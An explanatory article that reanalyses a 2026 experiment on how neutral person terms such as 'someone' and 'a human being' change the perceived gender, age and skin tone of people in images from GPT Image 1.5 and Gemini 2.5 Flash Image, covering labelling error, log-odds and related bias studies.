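# How words such as "someone" and "a human being" change the gender of people in AI-generated images

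## How a prompt becomes a picture of a person, and how the results are counted

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. When the prompt mentions a person without naming a gender, the person in the picture still tends to look like a man or a woman. The same generator can produce very different mixes of men and women for phrases that people treat as interchangeable, such as "someone" and "a human being".

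The choice of words in a prompt matters to anyone who uses these pictures, especially researchers who study bias. They usually run a bias audit, in which they choose some prompts, generate many images from each and count the kinds of people who appear. If replacing a word with a near-synonym changes the count, an audit that uses only one phrase measures the effect of that phrase as well as the generator's bias.

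### Words for an unspecified person

"Someone", "a person", "an individual" and "a human being" are person terms, which are words or phrases that refer to a human without stating gender. "Someone" is an indefinite pronoun, while the others are noun phrases made of an article and a noun. "Individual" is common in legal and official prose. Writers tend to use "a human being" when they contrast people with animals or machines. "Someone" is common in everyday talk about a person whom the speaker cannot or need not name, often a person who is doing something. A generator's training data may well pair each phrase with different kinds of pictures. For commercial models, only the companies could check this.

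Researchers who swap these terms usually expect the meaning to stay the same. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) chose the four phrases above because people commonly treat them as equivalent. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) begins its prompts with "a person" and adds variants that begin with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". The last two are looser substitutes because they also state a relationship, and a colleague is presumably an adult with a job.

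A bare person term such as "someone" or "a human being" can be the subject of a neutral prompt, which states no gender, race or age for the person. "Neutral" describes only the wording, not the resulting image. "A doctor" is also neutral in this sense, but occupations have strong gender associations of their own, which is a good reason to study bare person terms separately.

### From prompt to picture

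In some products, a language model expands or alters the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, a step called prompt rewriting. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, the user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", without making clear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. A rewriter could similarly specify a person's gender when the user hasn't.

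Developers cannot always see the revised text. When they request images through a conversation with one of OpenAI's main language models, that model automatically revises the prompt and the response includes the new version. When they request images directly from OpenAI's GPT image models, they do not get a revised prompt back, according to OpenAI's *Images* reference page. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool for Imagen, a family of image models separate from Gemini. The tool is on by default for several Imagen versions and returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words.

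Next, the software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A text encoder then adjusts those numbers to reflect context, so that "being" has different values in "human being" than in "for the time being", and outputs the result as the text embedding. In a generator with a separate encoder, the image-making part receives the prompt only as this embedding.

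*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) describes the remaining steps for Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models (models whose published parameters let researchers run and inspect them). These are diffusion models, which start from random noise. A network removes the noise gradually over a fixed number of steps, and at each step a mechanism called cross-attention lets the text embedding guide the image. A decoder then converts the denoised numbers into pixels. The jaw, hair and clothes take shape together as the noise is removed, and no line of code sets the person's gender to "man" or "woman".

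Older diffusion models mostly encoded text with CLIP or T5, comparatively small networks that take in only the prompt. Many recent ones use a large language model instead. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) describes four open examples. SANA joins a long instruction to the user's prompt and encodes the two together. Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 pass a language model's internal numbers straight to the image-making part, so the language model need not write a new prompt. FLUX.2 encodes the prompt with a language model and can also expand it beforehand. These designs add a place for a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the language model processes along with the user's words.

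Park and colleagues write the whole process as two functions:

*e* = *f*(*u*; *s*) and *x* = *g*(*e*, ε)

Here *u* is the user's prompt, *s* the system prompt, *e* the text embedding, ε the random noise and *x* the finished image. Replacing "a human being" with "someone" changes *u* but not *s*, *f* or *g*. If a rewriter processes the prompt first, the replacement may also change what the rewriter adds.

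Some generators, called autoregressive models, make an image roughly as a language model makes text. They produce one token after another, drawing each at random from a weighted list of options. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, unlike its predecessor DALL·E 3, which was a diffusion model.

That leaves much unknown, so outside researchers have studied the pictures for clues. *VTBench* (2025) argues that GPT-4o is fully autoregressive, partly because it tends to turn unreadable lettering into coherent words, whereas a diffusion model would tend to keep it garbled. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) reports evidence of diffusion. It used a classifier to distinguish between two known designs, with 10,000 images generated from each, and the classifier consistently grouped GPT-4o's images with those from the diffusion design. The two papers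 could both be partly right if an autoregressive model plans the image and a diffusion stage draws the pixels. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nicknamed Nano Banana, among hybrids of that kind. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image* page says each image uses 1,290 tokens, which is consistent with either design.

None of this research examined GPT Image 1.5, the OpenAI model that Balestri tested. OpenAI's newer *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers safety tests but not the architecture. The same is true of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which describes the training data only as a mix of public internet material, partners' data and material from users and trainers. Balestri therefore treats both commercial generators as black boxes. An outsider can change the words in a prompt and count the faces in the images, but cannot trace what a word does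 inside the encoder.

### Why a default is a distribution

Running the same prompt twice normally produces pictures of two different people, because a diffusion model starts each run from new random noise and an autoregressive model makes new random draws. If a rewriter rewords the prompt first, its text can also vary between runs.

With open-weight models, researchers can control this randomness by fixing the seed, the number the software uses to generate its noise. Wu and colleagues did this for sets of three prompts that differed only in the word "person", "woman" or "man". The three images in each set started from the same noise, so the differences between them came from the word. Balestri did not fix seeds and kept the default settings, as an ordinary user would, but relied on large numbers of images instead.

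A generator's default is the kind of person it shows most often when the prompt doesn't specify one, so it has to be estimated from many runs. In the notation above, it is a property of the distribution of *x* when *u* stays fixed and ε varies. One picture of a man shows little more than that the prompt can produce men.

An average over many prompts can hide large differences between them. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, 79% of the figures were male across neutral prompts about individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor". OpenAI generated 20 images per prompt. If every prompt had followed the same 79 to 21 split, about 99% of the prompts would have produced at least one man and one woman, but only 46% did. More than half produced a single gender in all 20 images. Those prompts could still produce the other gender occasionally. A prompt that yields a woman one time in twenty will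 give 20 men in a row about 36% of the time.

### Who counts as a man or a woman

Each picture then needs a gender label. Human annotators can supply it, but audits now cover thousands or millions of images, so software usually labels them and people check a sample. Both methods record perceived gender, which is judged from a figure's appearance. A generated figure has no self-identified gender for the label to contradict, which Girrbach and colleagues give as a reason why labelling it this way is more acceptable than labelling photographs of real people.

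Balestri used DeepFace, a face-analysis library that finds the largest face in an image and classifies it as a man's or a woman's. Balestri treats the output as a consistent proxy rather than as truth. Girrbach and colleagues used a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and produces a text answer. They first cropped the picture to each detected person, because the model might otherwise label the person based on the surroundings (as a man because there is a car, for example). They then prompted the model to label the person "female", "male" or "unclear". They report near-perfect accuracy against human labels.

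An "unclear" option can leave many images out of the count. Girrbach and colleagues discarded images with no person, with nobody of identifiable gender, or with at least one man and one woman together. They also dropped a prompt for a given model if fewer than 100 of its 200 images remained. They kept about 2.3 million of about 3.2 million images. Percentages from such a study describe only the images that were kept. If a wording produced more people seen from behind, those people would not be counted, whatever gender a viewer might have guessed.

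DeepFace's two-way label has the opposite problem, because it classes every ambiguous face as a man or a woman. Suppose one phrase yields more androgynous faces than another, and the software classes most of them as women. The results would seem to show a shift from men to women, when part of the change was from clearly gendered faces to ambiguous ones. A two-way label also cannot record non-binary people. Girrbach and colleagues kept to two genders because current generators do not produce features that clearly indicate a non-binary person, and because labelling models rarely assign that label. Park and colleagues allowed three gender categories but still list fixed categories as a limitation of their study.

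Labelling software also makes mistakes, and makes them more often for some groups than others. *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers, found near-perfect results on lighter-skinned men and error rates above 30% on darker-skinned women, as Balestri recounts. Those products are old now. Park and colleagues compared several vision-language models as judges and report agreement rates of 82% for one and 91% for another. Those rates cover gender, ethnicity, age and appearance together, and gender is probably the easiest of the four to judge.

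### Male share, wording sensitivity and log-odds

The basic measure is the male share, the percentage of labelled images in which the figure is perceived as a man. With *M* images of men and *W* of women, it is *M* / (*M* + *W*). Girrbach and colleagues report the female ratio, which is one minus the male share. Wording sensitivity is how much the male share changes when only the wording of the prompt changes. If "a person" gives 70% men and "an individual" gives 80%, the generator's wording sensitivity for that pair is 10 percentage points.

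Percentage points are easy to understand but mislead near the ends of the scale. If 99% of the people a generator draws are men, a new word can raise that share by only one point, however strongly it pushes the generator towards men. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. The odds are the number of men divided by the number of women, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*M* / *W*). They are zero for an even split, positive for a male majority and negative for a female majority.

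Two hypothetical generators each make 100 images per phrase. Changing the phrase raises the number of men from 50 to 60 in the first generator and from 1 to 10 in the second.

| Male share | Change in points | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiply by | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 1 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 1% to 10% | 9 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 9 | 11 | 2.40 |

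The two shifts are nearly the same size in percentage points, but the second is about six times as large in log-odds. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many more men will appear in a set of illustrations, while log-odds are more useful for comparing a word's effect on two generators with very different defaults.

Log-odds have their own weaknesses near 0% and 100%, where they are most useful. If a phrase yields no men, the logarithm is undefined, so analysts commonly add half an image to each count. Labelling errors also distort log-odds more there. Suppose the software mislabels 5% of men as women and 5% of women as men. A rise from 50% to 60% men would be measured as 50% to 59%. A rise from 1% to 10% would be measured as roughly 6% to 14%, and the elevenfold increase in the odds would shrink to a factor of about 2.6.

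## Four neutral phrases tested in GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image

Balestri's experiment, which appeared in February 2026, used four prompts: "a human being, photorealistic", "a person, photorealistic", "an individual, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times in OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 ("GPT" below) and 400 times in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ("Gemini"), producing 1,600 images per model and 3,200 in all. Balestri set the resolution to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, left all other settings at the companies' defaults, and did not select or filter the results.

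The face detector found a face in all 3,200 pictures, which Balestri attributes to the word "photorealistic". Missing images therefore can't have distorted the percentages. DeepFace estimated each person's age and race as well as their gender.

### The share of men under each phrase

Balestri reports percentages. Multiplying them by the 400 images per phrase from each model gives counts that add up to Balestri's totals for each model.

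| Phrase | GPT: men out of 400 | GPT: male share (95% interval) | Gemini: men out of 400 | Gemini: male share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 397 | 99.2% (97.8 to 99.7) | 54 | 13.5% (10.5 to 17.2) |
| an individual | 368 | 92.0% (88.9 to 94.3) | 41 | 10.2% (7.6 to 13.6) |
| a person | 255 | 63.7% (58.9 to 68.3) | 4 | 1.0% (0.4 to 2.5) |
| someone | 110 | 27.5% (23.4 to 32.1) | 2 | 0.5% (0.1 to 1.8) |

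The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook one when a share is close to 0% or 100%. They reflect only chance variation between runs.

None of the four GPT intervals overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between phrases in that model. A user who asked GPT for ten pictures of "a human being" would get ten men about 93% of the time, but would almost never get ten men by asking for "someone".

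GPT is very sensitive to wording, even apart from the switch from a male to a female majority under "someone". The male share falls by about 36 points between "a human being" and "a person", and by another 36 between "a person" and "someone".

GPT produced a larger share of men than Gemini under every phrase. The gap was 86 percentage points for "a human being" and 27 for "someone". But both models produced mostly women for "someone", so Balestri's statement that they have opposite gender defaults under all the phrasings is wrong for that phrase. This is loose wording rather than an oversight, since Balestri calls the result a "dramatic inversion" elsewhere in the paper.

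GPT's default also depends on which phrases are tested. Balestri's overall figure of 70.6% men is an average over these four phrases. It would be 85% without "someone" and 61% without "a human being".

Older image generators also differed in the gender they gave an unspecified person. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports a test of the one-word prompt "person" in two of them, with 50 images from each. DALL·E 2, an earlier OpenAI model, produced 70% men, while Stable Diffusion produced 66% women. With so few images, the DALL·E 2 figure could easily be off by a dozen points, but the two models clearly leaned in opposite directions. Balestri's study also compares different phrases within each model.

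### Whether wording matters in Gemini

According to Balestri, changes of wording had a "negligible impact" on who appeared in Gemini's pictures. This looks reasonable in percentage points, since Gemini's male share ranged over 13 points and GPT's over about 72. But log-odds give a fairer comparison because Gemini's shares are all low.

| Phrase | GPT: log-odds of a man | Gemini: log-odds of a man |
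|---|---|---|
| a human being | 4.89 | −1.86 |
| an individual | 2.44 | −2.17 |
| a person | 0.56 | −4.60 |
| someone | −0.97 | −5.29 |
| Highest minus lowest | 5.85 | 3.44 |

Replacing "someone" with "a human being" multiplied the odds that the image showed a man by about 350 in GPT and about 31 in Gemini. GPT was more sensitive to the wording, but the effect in Gemini was not negligible.

These ranges are less precise than they look because each depends on a very small count at one end (three women for GPT's "a human being" and two men for Gemini's "someone"). The 95% interval runs from 4.7 to 7.0 for GPT's range and from 2.0 to 4.9 for Gemini's. Adding half an image to each count lowers GPT's range to 5.7 and Gemini's to 3.2.

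To avoid relying on two or three pictures, the phrases can be combined in pairs. In Gemini, "a human being" and "an individual" together produced 95 men in 800 images, while "a person" and "someone" together produced 6 in 800. A chi-square test on all four phrases gives a value of 87 with 3 degrees of freedom. If wording made no difference to the labels, a value that large would occur far less than once in a billion experiments.

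The models also differ less when the phrases are grouped this way. From the lower pair of phrases to the upper pair, the log-odds rise by 2.9 in Gemini and by 3.3 in GPT, a difference too small to mean much with these counts. GPT's wider overall range comes mostly from large differences within each pair, such as the one between "a person" and "someone". Gemini shows no clear differences within pairs, but its pictures include so few men that any would be hard to see.

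Calling the differences between the four phrases "negligible" is fair for some purposes, such as illustration, because Gemini produces mostly women with any of them. But if DeepFace's labels are right, the model doesn't treat the phrases as equivalent.

### The same order in both models

In both models, "a human being" gave the highest share of men, followed by "an individual", "a person" and "someone". The order is the same even though the models come from different companies and have very different defaults. One possible explanation is that both learned similar associations from similar training data.

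Four phrases can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly 1 time in 24. A match is therefore weak evidence that the rankings are related, especially if a reader notices it only after seeing the table, when other patterns might have seemed just as striking.

The match is even weaker because the Gemini data do not establish the full order. "A person" produced four men and "someone" produced two, so the phrases would have tied if one picture for "a person" had shown a woman instead and one for "someone" had shown a man. "A human being" and "an individual" differ by 13 men, a gap that would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the phrases were equivalent. The data do establish that these two phrases give more men in Gemini than "a person" and "someone" do. Two unrelated rankings of the four phrases would have the same top two 1 time in 6.

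More phrases would be needed to tell whether the models share this order. With eight person terms and a few hundred images of each, a close match between the models would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

### Whether labelling errors could produce the flip

All of these counts depend on DeepFace, which might have labelled soft-featured men as women under "someone". The extreme cells in the table give some idea of how often it makes such mistakes. Let *t* be the true male share, meaning the share that careful human viewers would report. Let *a* be the fraction of men whom DeepFace labels as women, and *b* the fraction of women whom it labels as men. Then:

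measured male share = *t*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *t*)*b*

For "someone", DeepFace labelled only 0.5% of Gemini's pictures as men. If nearly all of those figures look like women, *b* can't be much more than 0.5% for them. Similarly, DeepFace labelled only 0.8% of GPT's pictures of "a human being" as women, so *a* can't be much more than 0.8% for those. Allowing for chance, the upper limits are about 1.8% for *b* and 2.2% for *a*.

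With errors that small, GPT's true male share for "someone" would be between 26% and 28%, close to the measured 27.5%. DeepFace would have to mislabel at least 45% of the men in the "someone" images as women for men to be the majority. It would have to mislabel about 72% of them for "someone" and "a human being" to have the same true male share.

The weak point is the assumption that DeepFace makes errors at the same rate on different sets of pictures. The men GPT draws for "a human being" might all be easy to classify, with beards and short hair. DeepFace could then classify them correctly and still misclassify many of the men GPT draws for "someone".

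Two papers give good reason to doubt DeepFace's gender labels. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested DeepFace on 40,000 images from eight generators, made with prompts that specified who should appear. DeepFace labelled gender correctly in 81.3% of them, while another classifier, FairFace, did so in 99.2%. An earlier paper, *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024), also found DeepFace mediocre on generated faces, with an average F1 score of 0.81 for gender (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). Error rates near 19% are far above the limits from Balestri's extreme cells. The most likely reason is that DeepFace is very accurate on some kinds of generated faces and poor on others.

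*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that DeepFace recognised 64.0% of the women in pictures of "intelligent" women as female, but only 18.5% in pictures of "unintelligent" women. Changing one adjective in the prompt altered the faces enough to make the gender labels unreliable. Changing the person term could conceivably have a similar effect.

In that research, though, the classifiers misclassified women more often than men, even when the faces were neutral. If DeepFace mislabelled women as men in GPT's pictures of "someone", that would not create a false majority of women, because the true share of women would be higher than 72.5%.

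The mistake could also hide women among the 397 apparent men under "a human being", but probably not many. If DeepFace recognised only 18.5% of the women there, as in its worst result above, the three it found would represent about 16 women, or 4% of the pictures. GPT's pictures would still have gone from almost all men under "a human being" to mostly women under "someone". Labelling errors are therefore very unlikely to explain the change, unless DeepFace mistook men for women in GPT's pictures of "someone", the opposite of its usual mistake.

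Mislabelling by DeepFace could much more easily explain Gemini's smaller wording effect. Even if every figure looked like a woman to a human viewer, DeepFace would reproduce Gemini's results by labelling about 13% of women as men under "a human being", 10% under "an individual" and 1% or less under the other two phrases. Those error rates are well within the range that other researchers have measured, and they could easily differ between phrases if, say, "a human being" produced plainer faces with less makeup. Mislabelling could also explain why the phrases rank in the same order in both models, since the same two phrases might produce plainer faces in each and so raise the apparent number of men.

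Another researcher could easily check this by running FairFace on the images or looking at them, since Balestri published all 3,200 together with the code. The check could start with the 54 supposed men in Gemini's pictures of "a human being" and the 290 supposed women in GPT's pictures of "someone".

### Age, race and skin tone

Balestri also reports the average apparent age for each phrase and the average skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

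| Phrase | GPT: mean age | Gemini: mean age | GPT: mean Monk tone | Gemini: mean Monk tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 33.7 | 24.1 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| an individual | 32.9 | 25.3 | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| a person | 31.2 | 28.1 | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| someone | 29.0 | 28.5 | 3.42 | 4.49 |

In GPT, the phrases that produce more men also produce older figures, while in Gemini they produce younger ones. The differences are too large to be due to chance. Balestri's statistical test implies that individual ages vary by about 3.5 years around the mean, so 400 images are enough to estimate each mean to within about a third of a year.

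The mix of men and women can account for the average ages in GPT's images almost by itself. If GPT's men average about 34 years and its women about 27, whichever phrase is in the prompt, the overall average should be 33.2 years for "an individual" and 31.4 for "a person". The reported averages are 32.9 and 31.2. The values for men and women were chosen to fit the averages for "a human being" and "someone".

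That explanation fails for Gemini. If the faces labelled as women had the same average age of 28.5 under "a human being" as under "someone", the 54 men under "a human being" would need an average age below zero to bring the overall mean down to 24.1. DeepFace must therefore have estimated lower ages for the faces labelled as women too. This is further evidence that the wording affects Gemini's images, and it doesn't depend on whether those 54 figures really look like men.

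DeepFace estimates ages poorly. In the tests for *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, it put only 37% of generated faces in the correct one of five age bands. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* found that DeepFace underestimates ages, particularly men's. If so, the real age gap between the men and women in GPT's images may be wider than seven years. The average ages are better evidence that the images changed than of how old the people in them look.

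Race hardly varied. DeepFace classified 96.9% of GPT's figures and 95.9% of Gemini's as white. GPT's 1,600 images also included 38 people labelled Black, 6 Asian and 6 Latino Hispanic. Gemini's included 42 people labelled Latino Hispanic and 23 Middle Eastern, but none labelled Black or Asian. Balestri says the pattern was stable across phrases but tabulates it only by model. The counts for the smaller groups are uncertain because DeepFace got race right in only 76% of the generated images in the 40,000-image test.

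Balestri measured skin tone separately from DeepFace's judgement of race, first correcting the colours of each picture by using the background to estimate the lighting. The software then masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils, lips and facial hair, grouped the remaining skin pixels by colour, and matched the dominant colour to the nearest shade on each scale. Wording affected skin tone more in Gemini than in GPT, although it affected gender less. On the Monk scale, Gemini's averages ranged from 4.16 for "a human being" to 5.14 for "a person", while GPT's stayed within about 0.4 of a step.

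Balestri's comments on skin tone do not always match the tables. One passage singles out "someone" as the phrase that produces type V skin, the second-darkest of six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, in Gemini's images. In the table, type V is most common for "an individual", at 5.8% of Gemini's results (23 images), compared with 1.0% for "a human being" and 0.5% (two images) for "someone".

Another passage links "someone" and "a person", the phrases that gave Gemini the most women, with darker skin. The skin-tone results for "a person" fit this, but those for "someone" were almost the same as for "an individual" on the Monk scale (4.49 against 4.46) and clearly lighter than for "an individual" on PERLA, a second scale that Balestri used.

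Balestri attributes the supposed link to makeup. The generators often gave women blush and warm contouring, which the software measures as darker skin. GPT's averages for the four phrases don't show this effect, since "someone" produced by far the most women but has the lightest average skin tone. Makeup could still darken the women's readings within each phrase, but it can't explain GPT's differences in skin tone between phrases.

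### One sentence frame at one moment

All four prompts consist of a bare phrase followed by "photorealistic". People usually ask for something more specific, such as someone reading on a train or a person holding an umbrella, and the activity brings its own associations. The experiment can't show whether "someone" still produces mostly women in GPT when the prompt describes a scene. "Photorealistic" may also affect the results, perhaps by steering both models towards the style of a studio portrait.

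Four phrases are also too few to show which features of a phrase affect the gender of the people in the images. "Someone" differs from the other three in both grammar and tone, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Balestri suggests that "someone" has female associations inside GPT. The results fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with a hidden rewriting step that expands "someone" differently from "a human being".

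The unfixed seeds are a smaller problem. They don't bias the percentages, but without matched pairs of images, nobody can see whether changing the word turns a particular figure from a man into a woman. Nobody can regenerate exactly the same images either.

The images also come from a short period. OpenAI lists a version of GPT Image 1.5 dated December 16, 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Balestri warns that companies update these systems often and that the results apply only to the versions available at the time.

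### The search for a repeat

It may already be impossible to repeat the test exactly with GPT Image 1.5, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on December 1, 2026. OpenAI also scheduled its successor, GPT Image 2, to shut down on February 10, 2027. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released GPT-Image-2.5 in September 2026 and GPT-Image-2.6 in November. Google's older model has lasted longer. On September 18, 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, but said it would keep them running until further notice. Its newer image models include Nano Banana 2 and, since October, Nano Banana 2.1.

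No published study appears to have run the four phrases on any of these successors. Harvard College's *Thesis Investigates AI-Image Bias* describes the closest thing to an independent repeat, a senior thesis by Gauri Sood that used an earlier OpenAI model. Sood asked GPT-Image-1, inside ChatGPT, to "render a realistic image of a human", and most of the results were young white men. In a later experiment, Google's Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) tended to produce young white women. Both results match Balestri's for "a human being".

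Sood also replaced "human" with synonyms, and GPT-Image-1's defaults did not change. That could be evidence against a gender flip, but the article neither lists the synonyms nor gives percentages. If they were words like "person" and "individual", one would still expect a majority of men, based on Balestri's table. If they included "someone", the two results conflict, though the model version or ChatGPT's revision of prompts could explain the difference.

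*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested newer models for bias with a different measure. It scores how stereotyped the pictures from 1,831 neutral prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, the highest of four models, and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. These scores cannot be converted into male shares. Nano Banana 2 also returned no image for 21% of the requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions. If it did so more often for some person terms than others, a repeat of Balestri's experiment would have missing pictures, a problem the original avoided.

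*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) measures how often GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2 produce biased pictures of a short story. For photographs from English prompts, the rate was 23% for GPT Image 1.5 and 18% for GPT Image 2. For comics, it was 39% and 40%. Since the improvement in photographs did not extend to comics, there is little reason to assume that it would extend to a bare phrase like "someone".

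Older open-weight models also give no reason to expect steady progress. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, using 8,000 images in total. SDXL had a stronger gender skew than both the earlier SD 1.5 and the later SD 3 Medium. The effect of "someone" on GPT's images may therefore have disappeared or grown in the newer versions.

If GPT-Image-2.6 behaves like GPT Image 1.5, 20 pictures each of "someone" and "a human being" would be enough to show the gender difference between the two phrases. Detecting Gemini's smaller effect would take roughly 70 of each, and a person would have to look at the faces.

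## Two studies in which changing the person term mattered little

Girrbach and colleagues made about a thousand times as many pictures as Balestri. They too compared "someone" with "a person" and "an individual", but they found only small differences. Their prompts placed the person in a scene, whereas Balestri's contained only the phrase and the word "photorealistic". Sood's prompts at Harvard were almost as bare as Balestri's, and the default gender also stayed the same when the synonym changed.

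### Five openings for 3,217 scenes

Girrbach and colleagues collected 3,217 activities, places, objects and occupations and wrote a neutral prompt for each. They wrote five versions of every prompt, one for each of those three phrases and one each for "a friend" and "a colleague". Five open-weight models each generated 40 images for every version.

After filtering, 71% of the images remained. The minimum of 100 usable images applied to the five versions of a prompt combined, so a prompt could pass even if most of its images came from two or three openings. "A friend" and "a colleague" both imply a second person, so they may well have produced more pictures of a man and a woman together, which the researchers discarded. The other three openings, which are the ones Balestri tested, are easier to compare with one another.

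The labels look more reliable than DeepFace's. The vision-language model agreed with the human label in 228 of the 229 cases that the researchers checked. The true error rate could still be as high as 2.4%, but errors at that rate in both directions would shrink a difference between two openings by only about 5%, which is too little to hide an effect like the one in GPT Image 1.5.

An appendix to the paper compares the openings by their deviation from the mean. If *r*₁ to *r*₅ are the female ratios under the five openings, the deviation of the first opening is:

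*d*₁ = *r*₁ − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄ + *r*₅) / 5

Subtracting the mean removes whatever the openings have in common, including the scenes' strong gender associations. The models tended to draw women in caring roles and men doing technical or physical work.

The deviations were small. Relative to the other openings, "an individual" leaned towards men and "a person" towards women, though a model could still draw mostly men for "a person". By comparison, the same calculation on Balestri's four phrases in GPT Image 1.5 puts "a human being" 29 percentage points to the male side of the mean and "someone" 43 points to the female side.

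Balestri's two models also generated more men for "an individual" than for "a person", so the studies agree on the direction of the difference for that pair, though not on its size. This is only weak evidence that the words carry similar associations in different models, because two unrelated results would agree in direction half the time.

Chance strongly affects the results for a single scene in this study but hardly affects the averages. If a model draws men and women equally often for some scene, the male share in 40 images will typically miss 50% by about 8 percentage points. Two openings would have to differ by roughly 22 points for us to be confident that the difference for that scene was real. Across all scenes, each opening has an average of about 92,000 usable images per model, which reduces the typical error to less than 0.2 points. Even a lean too small for any user to notice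 can therefore be statistically significant.

### Synonyms for "human" in Sood's thesis

Sood's thesis, *Who Is Human? Biases in Frontier Image Generation Models*, won a 2026 Hoopes Prize, Harvard's award for outstanding undergraduate work. Lindsey Davis and Mahzarin Banaji supervised it, according to The American Bazaar. Banaji is a psychologist known for the Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to measure associations that people may not report. Harvard keeps copies of winning theses in its archives and at Lamont Library, but Harvard College's article appears to be the only public account of the results.

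Sood ran dozens of exploratory trials and reported six studies. GPT-Image-1 still drew mostly young white men when Sood replaced "human" with synonyms or changed the structure of the prompt. When Sood specified one trait, such as gender, the model still used its defaults for the rest, so a request for a woman would presumably have produced a young white woman.

The article leaves out much of the information needed to compare this with Balestri's experiment. Besides the missing percentages and list of synonyms, it omits the sample sizes, who or what labelled the pictures, and whether each request began a new ChatGPT conversation. If several requests shared one conversation, the earlier prompts and pictures could have influenced the later ones.

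Changing the person term can also shift the male share substantially without changing the default gender. GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men for three of Balestri's four phrases, yet its male share fell by about 36 percentage points between the first and the third. Sood's result therefore suggests that the synonyms Sood chose did not flip the default, but it gives little idea of how much they changed the male share.

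### Asking for several people with probabilities

The people did become much more varied when Sood changed the request to use an adapted version of verbalized sampling, which means asking a language model to list several possible answers and give a probability for each.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to counter mode collapse, a model's tendency to repeat the same few answers. The standard instruction asks for five possible responses, sampled at random from the full distribution, each with a text and a numerical probability. A variant asks only for unlikely responses, with probabilities below 0.10.

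They distinguish three kinds of request. Asked to "Tell me a joke about coffee", a collapsed model gives its most typical joke. Asked for five jokes, it gives its most typical *list*, which contains different jokes. Asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it should give an answer that resembles the spread of jokes it learned before developers tuned it to people's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking models to name US states. When asked directly, the models repeatedly named states such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to each state's frequency in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.12, where zero means the distributions are identical.) In creative writing, the method increased a measure of diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

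Sood's experiment also produced markedly greater diversity. Harvard College's article interprets this as a sign that the model has access to a more varied underlying distribution than its usual pictures show. That seems right in the weak sense that the system can produce many kinds of people without the user naming them. It is much less clear whether the method reveals how often the system "would" draw each kind.

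Asking a model for a list may be enough to produce variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a plain request for all the answers to simple questions with verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A model that has to list five people might make them different simply because repeating the same person makes a poor list.

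A model's stated probabilities can also differ from its behaviour. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested several prompts meant to correct this. One gave the model the frequencies of its earlier answers, such as the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, with an instruction to match a target distribution instead. Another guided the model through the steps of a random draw. The paper's title indicates that the models still could not sample from distributions they could describe.

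The obvious way to adapt verbalized sampling to images is to have the language model write several descriptions of people and then make an image from each. If a description mentions "an elderly woman", the image model only has to follow it. The added diversity would then come from the language model, and the image model's default for "a human" could be as narrow as before. Harvard College's article does not explain how Sood adapted the method, so its result doesn't show where the diversity came from.

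### Why "someone" might matter more in one study than another

Girrbach and colleagues tested three of Balestri's four phrases, including "someone", so the choice of synonyms cannot explain why they found so little effect. It could easily explain Sood's result, because the natural substitutes for "human" are other nouns, and a list of substitutes might well omit the pronoun "someone".

The most obvious difference between Balestri's prompts and those of Girrbach and colleagues is that only the latter described a scene. In a prompt about someone repairing a car, the car and the repair may largely determine the figure's gender, leaving the person term with less effect. Context can't explain why Balestri's results differ from Sood's, since neither Balestri's prompt nor Sood's basic prompt described a scene.

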